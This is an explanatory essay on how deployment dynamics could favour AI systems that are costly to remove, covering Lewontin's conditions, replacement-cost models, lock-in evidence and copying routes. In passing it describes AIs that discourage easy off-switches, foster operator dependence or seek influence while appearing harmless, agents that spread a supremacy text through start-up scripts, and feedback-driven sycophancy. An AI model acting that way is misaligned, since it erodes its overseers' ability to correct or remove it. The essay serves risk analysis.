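# Selection in Deployment for AI Systems That Are Hard to Remove

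## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Selection in deployment is a proposed process in which some kinds of AI system become more common than others because the organisations that use them keep and copy them at different rates. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) illustrates how this could favour systems that are hard to remove by comparing two imaginary AIs. One is easy to deactivate, and the other is so much a part of its operator's daily work that deactivating it would be inconvenient or difficult. The operator is much more likely to deactivate the first, which leaves the second to spread. This doesn't require either AI to want anything, or anyone to prefer a system that is hard to switch off. Hendrycks spends only a few sentences on the comparison and gives no data for it.

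An AI system is a model together with the prompts, memory, tools and connections through which an organisation uses it. Two firms that license the same model may therefore run very different systems. One might use a chat window, while the other's system reads the firm's files, holds two years of customer history and sends payments. The firm, agency or group that runs a system is its host organisation, or host. Removal cost is what the host loses or pays in taking the system out and replacing it, including rewriting the connections, retraining staff, losing the stored history and putting up with some weeks of mistakes. It excludes any difference in quality between the old system and the new one. A hard-to-remove system is one with a high removal cost, whether it is the best system on the market or a poor one.

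### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems differ in removal cost.
2. Hosts take systems with a high removal cost out of use less often than systems with a low one.
3. Hosts and suppliers copy and expand the systems that remain in use.
4. Copies resemble their originals, including in removal cost.

If all four hold, hard-to-remove systems make up a growing share of the systems in use, though no person and no AI system intends it. (A supplier may well intend it. Firms have long designed products that are awkward to leave, and that would speed things up. The argument just doesn't need it.)

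Few people would dispute that some systems are harder to remove than others. The argument also rests on the claim that, other things being equal, hosts tend to remove the harder ones less often. Suppose a company runs ten systems that are easy to remove and ten that are hard to remove, all equally useful, and a budget review drops six of the easy ones and two of the hard ones. Four easy ones and eight hard ones remain, so the hard-to-remove share has risen from a half to two thirds even though no one copied any system.

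Without copying, though, that change does not last. A company that drops systems every year and copies none ends up with no systems, and whatever it buys next may be easy to remove. For the trait to spread, somebody has to reproduce the survivors. A host might install the same system in a second office, a supplier might use a successful installation as a template for other customers, or a developer might train a successor on its predecessor's records. A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, can be copied exactly. But an exact copy in a new office could be as easy to remove as any other new system, because much of the difficulty of removing the original can lie outside it, in staff who are used to it and databases that engineers have rebuilt around it. This makes the premise that copies resemble their originals the one most open to doubt.

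### Lewontin's conditions

The argument takes its form from evolutionary biology. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in their traits (variation), those with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too (heritable fitness). Lewontin wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary change while all three hold.

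Weeding a vegetable plot is an everyday example. Some weeds have shallow roots and come out whole, while others have long, brittle roots that snap and grow back. The gardener pulls at all of them alike, but the brittle-rooted weeds survive more often and set more seed, and their seedlings tend to have brittle roots too. After some summers the plot is full of weeds that are hard to pull, although the gardener never intended this. Removing any one of the conditions would stop the process. If all the weeds had the same roots, weeding could not favour one kind over another. If the gardener used a weedkiller that worked equally well on every root, the mix would stay the same. If all the seed blew in from a neighbouring field each spring, the weeds that survived one year would not affect the next year's weeds.

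Lewontin emphasized how little the principles specify. They apply whether offspring resemble their parents because of genes or culture, and whatever the reason for differences in survival. They don't even require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. So a booming AI market with room for everybody would not by itself stop selection. Selection occurs if easy-to-remove and hard-to-remove systems leave use at different rates, even if they don't compete for the same job.

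Hendrycks applies the scheme to AI with "retention" in place of heredity, and he thinks AI easily meets that condition. It requires only that each generation of AIs copy, learn from or otherwise resemble the one before. He points out that developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that have worked well, even when they train a model from scratch. He adds that retention does not require reproduction, and bases this claim on the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations.

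Biologists and philosophers have repeatedly reworded the conditions for natural selection. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's 1970 summary perhaps the most commonly cited one and offers two new formulations. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes Lewontin's 1985 version, in which the heredity condition requires that offspring resemble their parents in their traits. The 1970 version requires that fitness itself be heritable. A copy of an AI system may meet the 1985 condition but not the 1970 one, because it can match the original in every weight and prompt and still lack whatever made the original hard to remove.

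Meeting the conditions also doesn't determine the outcome, because selection can act at more than one level at once. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle in the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal one. But moulds that have only the abnormal particle die, so both kinds of particle persist. Similarly, a hard-to-remove AI system might hold its place against other systems inside a firm while the firm loses ground to rivals that run better systems.

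### Why a system stays

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to sort incoming claims and is still using it five years later. Three explanations are possible and easy to confuse.

The system may simply be good. Each year the insurer compares it with the alternatives and finds it better, so the insurer would keep it even if switching cost nothing.

An insurer may also keep an AI system because replacing it would be too disruptive or expensive. A rival product sorts claims more accurately, but the old system feeds a payments database, two reporting tools and a fraud team whose members have partly forgotten how to read claims without it. The gain in accuracy would not justify the upheaval, though the insurer would switch if it could do so without disruption or expense. The four premises describe only this situation.

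Or the system may do things because they make its removal less likely. Hendrycks gives the examples of an AI that tells its operators that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable, and an AI that makes operators depend on it for their success or basic needs.

Hendrycks doesn't separate the last two ideas. He compares the two AIs under the heading of self-preserving behaviour, then goes straight on to ways an AI could improve its own odds. The comparison doesn't depend on such behaviour, since an accounting tool with no capacity for strategy would outlast its rivals for the same reason if removing it were expensive enough.

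The distinction matters because acting to stay requires much more of a system. The usual theoretical reason to expect such action is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, an idea that goes back to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work on "basic AI drives". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out what that idea does and doesn't establish. A system's modelled criterion favours continuing when the value of a policy that keeps it running exceeds the value of a policy that accepts interruption, V(continue) > V(stop), with the costs and consequences of both included. The inequality often fails. The task may be finished, another system may be about to take over, or the criterion may itself give weight to authorised interruption. Where the inequality holds, the system still needs a learned policy and an available action that could affect the interruption, so an incentive in an idealised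 model doesn't show that a system would successfully defeat an off-switch.

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher and critic of Hendrycks, makes the same distinction. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he finds it strange that writers on AI risk rely so heavily on this argument from useful sub-goals and neglect natural selection. He argues that the sub-goals argument depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation go together, whereas natural selection is a proven source of selfish creatures and works in any material.

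It is harder to separate good systems from systems that are hard to remove. Hosts connect a system to more of their work because it is good, so its quality in the first year makes it harder to remove by the fifth. An observer can't tell from five years of continuous use alone whether a host now keeps the system for its quality or because removing it is hard. That requires an independent estimate of how the alternatives would perform. Hendrycks also lists a trait that doesn't fit neatly into either category, which is merely appearing useful. A host that keeps a flattering but mediocre system has misjudged its quality, and would keep it even if nothing made switching hard.

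### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines might evolve dates back at least to 1863, when Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines", four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He supposed that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. The modern argument about AI starts closer to the idea of a system that acts to avoid being removed, but over time it has relied less and less on what any AI wants.

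Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes patterns that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies. These patterns can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression checks them. Machine learning searches through a huge number of candidate policies and keeps those that score well, and a policy that seeks influence will score well because doing the job is a good way to gain influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such policies, but he expects that they would at first gain ground mostly by being useful and looking harmless, and that people would then find them very hard to remove. His account includes both selection and difficulty of removal, but the policies it describes are ones that seek influence.

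Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, makes the argument without assuming an agent that seeks the outcome. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. His simple example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. His more worrying example is a "production web" of automated companies. He tells several versions of this story, changing whether management or engineering is automated first and whether banks fall behind or automate themselves. In each version, competition pushes towards the same result, in which the companies' facilities are so bound up with basic needs that people cannot stop them. In one, the companies are so hard to remove that governments could shut them down only by fighting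 a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company won't be enough, because the pressure that produced it remains and will produce another.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the harm such a process could do. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has reason to look after them, whereas one that lives on oil revenue can be less responsive. As AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has to plan this, because firms and governments following their local incentives are enough to bring it about. The loss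 of influence may also damage the usual means of correcting course, so that people could not recover even once they saw the problem.

Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss the removal of individual AI systems, but their argument suggests why it matters. A hospital that drops a bad scheduling system is using the kind of explicit influence they have in mind. As long as hosts can do this without too much difficulty, they can correct a bad choice. If hard-to-remove systems accumulate, more bad choices will persist, and hosts will lose the ability to change their minds even about systems that work well today. One mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* would make AI systems harder to remove. Firms and workers who expect a task to be automated stop investing in the human skills it needs, which leaves fewer people able to take over from the AI system.

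The most formal treatment, Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), models AI lineages that spread without any intention to reproduce. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail together, and people then decide which lineages to restore. If people favour the lineages that have benefited them, selection can favour helpful behaviour even though helping uses resources a lineage could have used to copy itself. This requires people to identify those lineages with a minimum accuracy. Once lineages can restore themselves easily enough, selection favours no helpfulness even if people choose perfectly. This part of the model does not include the difficulty of removing a system, but that difficulty would affect people's choices, because a host might restore a system it can't do without, whether or not the system has benefited it.

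### The opposing view

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows, because the conditions are minimal and evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the wild, variation is mostly small and accidental, and lines of descent stay largely separate. AI developers introduce changes deliberately, borrow freely from one another and sometimes replace a design wholesale. Most importantly, people with some foresight choose which variants to continue, and they can choose for docility and obedience, which makes the process more like the domestication of animals than like natural selection. On this view even a ruthless market does not amount to blind selection, because buyers and developers still decide what they want from a product. The speed at which developers replace models also supports the sceptics, since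 it leaves any one system little time to become entrenched. So does Internet Explorer, an example from Hendrycks's own paper. Microsoft made the browser necessary for certain websites and prevented users from removing it, but people abandoned it once it had become slow, unsafe and incompatible with much of the web, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs ever came to reproduce on their own, without human supervision, the competition among them would be truly Darwinian and a grave danger to human societies.

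## How a removal decision favours the system that is costlier to remove

Whether hosts remove hard-to-remove systems less often depends on what they do when a better system becomes available. Suppose a more accurate rival to the insurer's claims-sorting AI system has just come on the market.

### From noticing a rival to signing the order

Someone at the insurer has to notice the rival. A claims manager might hear about it from a friend at another firm, or go looking because the current system keeps making the same mistakes. How hard people look depends partly on whether they could act on what they find. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a firm that buys an AI system and decides how closely to monitor it for harm. Monitoring costs money, and it pays only if the evidence helps the firm recover part of its losses, for instance by letting it credibly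 threaten to leave. With no switching cost, the firm could recover a fraction δ of its losses. A switching cost of s reduces that fraction to δ/(1 + s), so the firm monitors less. In the paper's worked example, raising s from 1 to 9 cuts monitoring from 0.10 to 0.03 on the model's own scale and raises the probability of harm from 27% to 37%.

Those numbers are hypothetical, and the firm in the model is watching for harm, not for better products. Still, an insurer that couldn't leave its system has little reason to compare it with others. If so, a high removal cost protects a system before anyone has considered the alternatives. Some hosts don't look for alternatives until they have to. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that moved applications off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired, and estimated that 82% of these migrations came after the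 shutdown date.

Next, someone has to estimate what the rival is worth to this insurer by running both systems on old claims and comparing the results. Accuracy is only part of the comparison. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, a 2026 case study of a commercial question-answering system, describes a product team that had to change models about once a year. Any replacement had to keep up the quality that existing customers were used to, respond fast enough in every region and not cost much more. Many developers skip the measuring. In Kim's sample, only 11% of the code changes added any testing or evaluation.

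The claims department would get most of the gain from the rival, but much of the disruption would fall on other teams. The payments team would have to rebuild its data feed, and the fraud team would have to get used to different mistakes. A team that has to do some of the work but gets none of the gain has good reason to object, and to describe its share of the work pessimistically.

An executive then decides whether to remove the system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), which studies how organisations give up harmful algorithms, defines abandonment as "a decision made from above", usually after calls from below. The executive therefore often knows about both the gain and the cost of removal only second-hand. Replacing the system is also riskier for the executive than keeping it, because everybody would hear about a botched replacement, while the money lost by keeping an adequate system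 appears in no report. Formal procedure may not correct for this, since few of the people surveyed for *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) reported a formal process even for deciding whether to build an AI system.

### The replacement rule

Leaving office politics aside, the executive's choice comes down to one comparison. The host replaces a system when the gain it expects over its planning period exceeds the removal cost:

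H × A > C

Here A is the rival's advantage in dollars a year, H is the number of years the host looks ahead, and C is the removal cost.

The figures in this example are invented. When the insurer installs its system, no rival is better. The best rival's advantage then grows steadily, reaching $100,000 a year after one year and $200,000 a year after two. The insurer counts two years of the advantage at its current level, so the expected gain from switching after t years is $200,000 × t. That gain equals a removal cost of $50,000 after three months and a removal cost of $300,000 after eighteen months.

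Suppose the insurer runs one system of each kind, and both fall behind at the same pace. When it reviews them at the end of the first year, replacing either would bring an expected gain of $200,000 before removal costs. The insurer therefore drops the system that costs $50,000 to remove and keeps the one that costs $300,000, even though the two are equally outdated.

As long as the removal cost is fixed, the rival's advantage will eventually outgrow it. Even a cost of $1 million would hold off replacement for only five years. Delay is enough to lower a removal rate, though. If each successor has the same removal cost as the system before it, and the rivals' advantage starts again from zero, the insurer will replace the cheap kind four times a year and the expensive kind twice every three years. (What this does to a whole population of systems depends on copying as well.)

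### A race between removal cost and rivals

Removal cost can also grow as people use a system. Say it starts at $50,000 and rises by g dollars a year. Replacement comes when the gain equals the cost, 200,000 × t = 50,000 + g × t, which gives

t = 50,000 / (200,000 − g)

If g is $150,000, the insurer replaces the system after one year, when the gain from switching and the removal cost are both $200,000. If g is $190,000, it replaces the system after five years. If g is $200,000 or more, it never does. With g at exactly $200,000, after ten years the rival would be worth $1 million a year more than the insurer's system and the expected gain from switching would be $2 million, but removal would cost $2.05 million. So a fixed removal cost only delays removal, while a cost that grows as fast as the gain from switching prevents it.

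The outcome also depends on how far ahead the host looks. In the same example, with a starting cost of $50,000, the time to replacement is:

| Yearly growth in removal cost | Host looks 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| $100,000 | never | 6 months | 3 months |
| $150,000 | never | 1 year | 4 months |
| $200,000 | never | never | 6 months |
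| $300,000 | never | never | never |

Economists modelled a similar race in the 1990s. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's *Learning By Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1994), people get better at a technology by using it, up to a limit, and lose part of that skill when they switch to a better one. They lose more skill when the upgrade is larger. A person who is very skilled with the old technology may do best never to switch, and so stop improving, while a less skilled person has less to lose, keeps switching and can eventually overtake them. Karp and Lee's *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology* (2000) extended the model to firms that care about future profits. These firms upgrade whenever short-sighted ones would, and usually in other situations too, even when upgrading temporarily lowers their profits. If firms are patient enough, overtaking never happens.

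The firms in Karp and Lee's version can climb only one grade of technology at a time, so their gain from upgrading doesn't grow while they wait. A host that can jump straight to the newest AI system gains more from switching the longer it waits. It gets stuck only if its removal cost keeps growing too, and that growth presumably levels off once the staff have forgotten how to do everything the system does for them and every database feeds into it.

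### What removal cost consists of

At least five things can make a system harder to remove: the records it holds, its connections to other software, staff's loss of skills, users' attachment to it, and fear of interruption. Some of these are much better documented than others.

An AI system that has dealt with customers for two years holds records that its successor will need. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested how well such records transfer. They had two small open-weight models store the same 48 invented histories in several formats, then had each model answer questions from the other's records. The results depended mostly on the format. When the records were summaries that a model had written in its own words, accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points in one direction of transfer and fell by 13.28 in the other. When they were facts in a fixed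 structure, accuracy hardly changed. Rewriting the summaries without the original history never brought the new model back to 90% of the accuracy it reached with its own records. Rewriting them with the original history did so in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of transfer. These results come from two small models and synthetic data, but they suggest that a host can avoid much of this loss of accuracy by keeping the raw history in a plain format.

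Connections are the easiest source to count. Kim measured how many lines of code developers added when they moved an application to a new model. The median was 6 lines for applications that only send prompts, 63 for those in which the model uses tools or acts as an agent, 155 for those that look things up in a document store, and 693 for those built on a fine-tuned model, which the developers had trained further for their own purpose. The increase is steep but modest in absolute terms, since 78% of the applications were of the simplest kind and a few hundred lines won't stop a large firm. Kim's sample includes only developers who did migrate, so it leaves out applications whose owners gave up. Changing the model inside an AI system is also a smaller job than removing the system.

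The best-known evidence on staff skill comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI assistance. When working without AI, these doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after it. Critics pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only nineteen doctors, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a study in which programmers who leaned on AI to learn a new code library gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code unaided. If effects like these are real and lasting, going back to people gets harder the longer a system has been in use. Switching to another AI system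 would avoid most of that difficulty.

User attachment has no comparable measurement. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that people who have confided in an AI for years find it psychologically as well as practically hard to leave, but this claim is theoretical. Attachment to a character also need not tie a user to one system. One AI companion user interviewed in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reported an attachment of six or seven years to a single role-play character, and had taken that character through Character.AI, ChatGPT, Kimi and Xingye.

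Surveys find that executives fear interruption. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) reports on a poll of 542 American executives by the software company Zapier in early 2026. Of these, 47% expected at least one key business function to stop working properly if their main AI supplier's services ended tomorrow, and another 27% said they relied on AI suppliers for most or all of their operations. Zapier has an interest in such answers because it sells software that makes switching suppliers easier. The question also describes a sudden loss, whereas a host that replaces a system can run the old and new ones side by side. Even if the fear is exaggerated, it raises the executive's estimate of C and delays replacement.

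None of these studies follows the same system for years, so nobody knows how large g is in practice, and there are signs that it can be negative. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to make its first move to a new model, and that the method it developed in the process cut the job to a couple of weeks. AI may push in the same direction. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will be able to carry out a whole migration, from matching data formats to testing connections, so that lock-in "evaporates" where it came only from the labour of moving. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that firms will use throwaway agents that cost almost nothing to set up, which would let them change suppliers at once. These forecasts are most plausible for connections and for records in a sensible format, and they don't obviously apply to forgotten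 skills.

### Why buyers undercount the cost

Buyers seem to expect that switching AI suppliers will be easy. In the Zapier survey, 89% of executives thought they could do it within four weeks, and 13% within a single day. Two thirds had already tried to move from one AI platform to another, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed outright or taken significantly more effort than they expected. A separate survey by IBM's research institute suggests one cause. *AI promise meets lock-in reality* (Wright, 2026) reports that 91% of the 1,000 senior executives surveyed admitted they didn't fully understand their dependencies on AI suppliers and models.

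Most of the removal cost doesn't exist yet on the day of purchase. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that switching costs arise when buyers make an investment specific to their current seller that they would have to repeat for a new one. At adoption, the insurer has not yet made that investment. Two equally good claims systems that would each cost $50,000 to remove today look the same to it, even if one has a g of zero and the other a g of $200,000. It may even prefer the second, because a system that reads more files and connects to more tools is often more useful.

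Sellers add to the problem because they don't usually commit to all their future prices and quality. Klemperer calls the result "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which sellers attract customers with a low price and later exploit them with a high one. In the simplest models the early bargain exactly offsets the later prices, so buyers lose nothing overall, but Klemperer thinks the outcome is usually worse. The bargain also gives buyers the wrong signals about when to switch.

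Underestimating the cost of removal helps a hard-to-remove system get adopted, but it can work against that system later. If the host still underestimates the cost when a rival appears, it will start a migration that it should postpone under the replacement rule. Some of the troubled migration attempts in the Zapier survey may have begun this way.

### When keeping the system is right, and when it isn't

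An insurer that declines to spend $300,000 for a gain of $200,000 has made no mistake. Rebuilding connections and retraining staff take time and money, and a host that ignored them would lose by switching. It should ignore only the money it has already spent. Having put two million dollars into a system is no reason to keep it, but a two-million-dollar replacement cost may be a very good one. It can even make sense to pass up a rival that satisfies the rule if a much better one is due in six months, because the host then pays the removal cost once instead of twice.

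It is hard to tell from market data whether hosts keep a product because removing it is costly or because they prefer it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, handled roughly 80% of the traffic at an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the fragments into which models split text). Open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. The paper concludes that users are paying for reliability, integration and the avoidance of migration costs. But reliability is part of a product's quality and would justify the premium even if switching were free. Since switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, migration costs may explain little of the premium there.

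A series of correct decisions can still lead to a bad outcome. In the example where the removal cost grows by $200,000 a year, the insurer applies its rule correctly every year and ends up $1 million a year worse off than it would be with the rival. The mistake, if there was one, was not spending a modest sum early on portable records and replaceable connections, which might have kept g down.

Some organisations keep models well past their usefulness without weighing the cost of removing them. Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser (2022), in *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, studied how the credit-rating agency Moody's rated securities backed by home loans between 2000 and 2007. Moody's knew that the market was changing, but it made only minor modifications to its models when substantial ones were needed. It did not change the data that went into the models, and it relied on simulations to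 account for future conditions. Different specialists were responsible for different parts of the model. When the financial crisis came, Moody's had to downgrade many securities that it had rated highly.

*Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review by the same three researchers, adds the case of Zillow, a property website that used its own price-prediction model to buy and resell homes. The model failed to adjust to a more volatile market in 2021, and in the last quarter of that year Zillow lost an average of $25,000 per home sold. Neither case shows that removal cost kept the model in place, and neither involved a modern AI system. Moody's updates may have made its models look more current than they were, and a host that believes its system is up to date has no reason to look for a rival.

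## What is copied when an AI system spreads

An insurer first installed its AI system in a claims office five years ago, and removing it from that office would now cost $300,000. The insurer installs an exact copy in a second office, where nothing depends on it yet and removing it would cost perhaps $50,000.

The missing $250,000 is built-up removal cost, which accumulates inside one host as people use a system. Built-in causes of removal cost are part of the system's design or behaviour, so they are copied with it. If the cost in the first office started at $50,000 and grew by $50,000 a year, the cost of removing the copy also starts at $50,000. It may then grow at the same rate, but that depends partly on how the second office uses the system.

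An insurer might have two AI systems that would each cost $300,000 to remove after five years. The first keeps its records in a plain format and is expensive to remove only because staff chose to build forty reports on top of it. The second stores its records in a form that only its supplier's software can read. If the insurer copies both into an office that builds no reports, the first copy stays cheap to remove, while the second becomes more expensive to remove with every claim it handles. A budget review might keep both originals because of their removal cost, but only the second system passes the cause of that cost on to its copy.

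Each cause of removal cost has a part that stays behind and a part that can travel:

| Cause | Stays with the first host | Can travel with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The stored history | A storage format that other systems can't read |
| Connections | Databases and reports that staff rebuilt around the system | A design that needs many connections to work |
| Lost skills | Staff who have forgotten the task | A design that does the whole task and leaves staff nothing to practise on |
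| Attachment | The user's shared history with the system | A manner that invites users to confide |
| Fear of interruption | Managers' worries about their own operations | A design that can't run alongside a replacement |

### Extension inside one host

The insurer can also spread its system without copying it. If the underwriters start using the claims system, it is already hard to remove on their first day, because they work from the same stored history and connections. Removing it would then disrupt two departments. The insurer may well have extended this system instead of buying another because it already held the firm's records and had access to its databases. Those features also make it hard to remove, so the same cause can favour both keeping a system and expanding it.

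Hendrycks tells a fictional story in which a company widens an AI's duties. For a year, the AI writes targeted advertisements from detailed human instructions. The company then finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on past successes. To carry out such open-ended tasks, the AI may get access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks expects people to stop checking its work as months go by without a correction.

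Whether this counts as spread depends on whether we count systems or tasks. The insurer still has only one system, but that system is hard to remove and now does twice as many tasks. Nobody seems to have measured whether hosts extend hard-to-remove systems more often than easily removed ones. They might not, since a manager who regrets depending on one system may buy a separate tool for the next department.

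### Reused prompts, memory files and templates

An engineer who has set up a good agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools) for one team will often reuse its files for the next. Copying the prompt and the list of tools copies the agent's design. If that design has the agent keep its notes as summaries in its own words, every agent made from it will do the same. In Goyal and Ray's tests, records of this kind transferred unevenly between models. If the engineer also copies the memory file, the new agent gets some of the accumulated history. The staff's habits and the rebuilt databases are not copied.

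Copying a file is exact, but agents also pass text on in their own words. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied texts that promote an idea and ask the reader to spread it. In one experiment, texts passed through chains of up to ten meetings in which pairs of agents exchanged messages. After each meeting, the agents lost everything except what they had saved in files. Some texts kept spreading just as well while their content changed. One began by urging agents to take a stance on AI rights and ended as a practice of treating the next agent as real, with no mention of rights. Another began as a claim about American dominance and ended as a remark about depending on a particular kind of computer. The agents had merged the texts with their existing instructions and retold them in a form they found more acceptable. The texts that kept their message longest tended to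 include orders to copy passages word for word.

A trait that made a system hard to remove would likewise survive this sort of retelling only if it helped the text spread or if something ensured exact copying.

In a second experiment, six coding agents shared a project, and the researchers gave one of them a text that urged AI supremacy. Some of the others adopted it and wrote start-up scripts to keep it in force. Deleting such a text from one agent would not get rid of it, so in this case the difficulty of removal was copied along with the text. The spread depended heavily on conditions, though. The researchers had bred the texts to spread, and a short warning in an agent's standing instructions stopped almost all of it.

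### Successor models

Suppliers make new models partly from old ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates the models in ChatGPT by first training a base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. An older model can therefore shape its successor through the answers it wrote and users' reactions to it.

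Users' reactions shaped the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

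OpenAI's checks before release did not catch this. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt late that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

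People rated answers one at a time, and their ratings probably made the next version more flattering than the last, though nobody at OpenAI wanted that. This is good evidence that feedback can pass a trait to a successor and even strengthen it. It is weaker evidence about how hard a system is to remove. Users may become more attached to a chatbot that always agrees, and OpenAI names emotional over-reliance among its concerns, but the new version had been in full use for only three days, and removing it took about 24 hours. Attachment needed time to build up. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o altogether that August, users who had known the model for months campaigned for its return and got it.

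A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it can't directly reward a system for being hard to leave. Usage patterns can, and OpenAI also looks at them when it tries out a new version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should count against flattery that people tire of, but not obviously against a system they have come to depend on, because they may be satisfied with it too.

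Traits can also pass to successors without serving any purpose. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins oddly often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward for playful style that was applied only to the Nerdy personality. As training went on, goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI adds that later training can reinforce such a habit, especially if developers train on the model's outputs. The company found and removed the cause, but a growing tendency to keep notes that no other model can use well would be much harder to spot than a word that is easy to count.

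A successor also takes over its predecessor's position. When a supplier replaces the model behind a product, the customer's stored conversations, connections and working habits stay in place, and the new model benefits from them. The difficulty of removal that built up around the old model can therefore outlast that model, whereas a copy in a new office starts without it. This inheritance does not depend on training. A model from another supplier could be just as similar to the old one and still start out much easier to remove.

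### Imitation by rival suppliers

A rival supplier can't copy the insurer's records or its staff's habits, but it can copy features that it sees working. Hendrycks gives the example of companies that imitated TikTok and pushed addictive short clips on their own users. Short clips keep people by forming a habit, so copying the format makes the imitator's product harder to give up too. Hendrycks also notes that Microsoft built its Edge browser on the technology underneath Google's Chrome. Microsoft copied what made Chrome fast and compatible with the modern web. This presumably had the opposite effect and made it easier to switch between the two browsers, because both now handle web pages in much the same way.

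Imitators can copy removal cost by mistake. Suppose a chatbot that remembers past conversations loses very few customers. A rival's product team concludes that people like memory and adds it. If many of those customers stayed only because they didn't want to lose two years of history, the rival has copied a cause of removal cost in the belief that it was copying a benefit. (It may well be both.)

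But the rival also wants the first supplier's customers, so it has reason to make switching easy, for instance by importing their old conversations. It benefits from making the other product easier to leave and its own harder to leave. If every supplier did both, the feature would spread through the whole market while any one system remained fairly easy to replace.

### Hosts that grow

The accumulated difficulty of removing an AI system could spread if its surroundings were copied along with it. A retailer might open fifty branches and run each like the old ones, with the same databases, procedures and training. Its AI system would then be hard to remove from every new branch almost from the start.

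The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey takes this idea much further in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). A transition in individuality happens when formerly independent things become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. The complex cell arose this way, from a partnership between two kinds of microbe. Rainey calls a transition autogenic when the new part comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from people. He considers whether AI systems might persist and influence human evolution without reproducing, form their own lineages that partner with people, or pass from parents to children as part of a child's development.

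He illustrates the last with a society in which institutions give each child an AI system derived from the ones their parents used. On his account, the rule of transmission matters, not the device. If the rule passes on the information that the parents' systems accumulated, the child's system has a history from its first day, and the difficulty of removal that built up in one generation is already present in the next.

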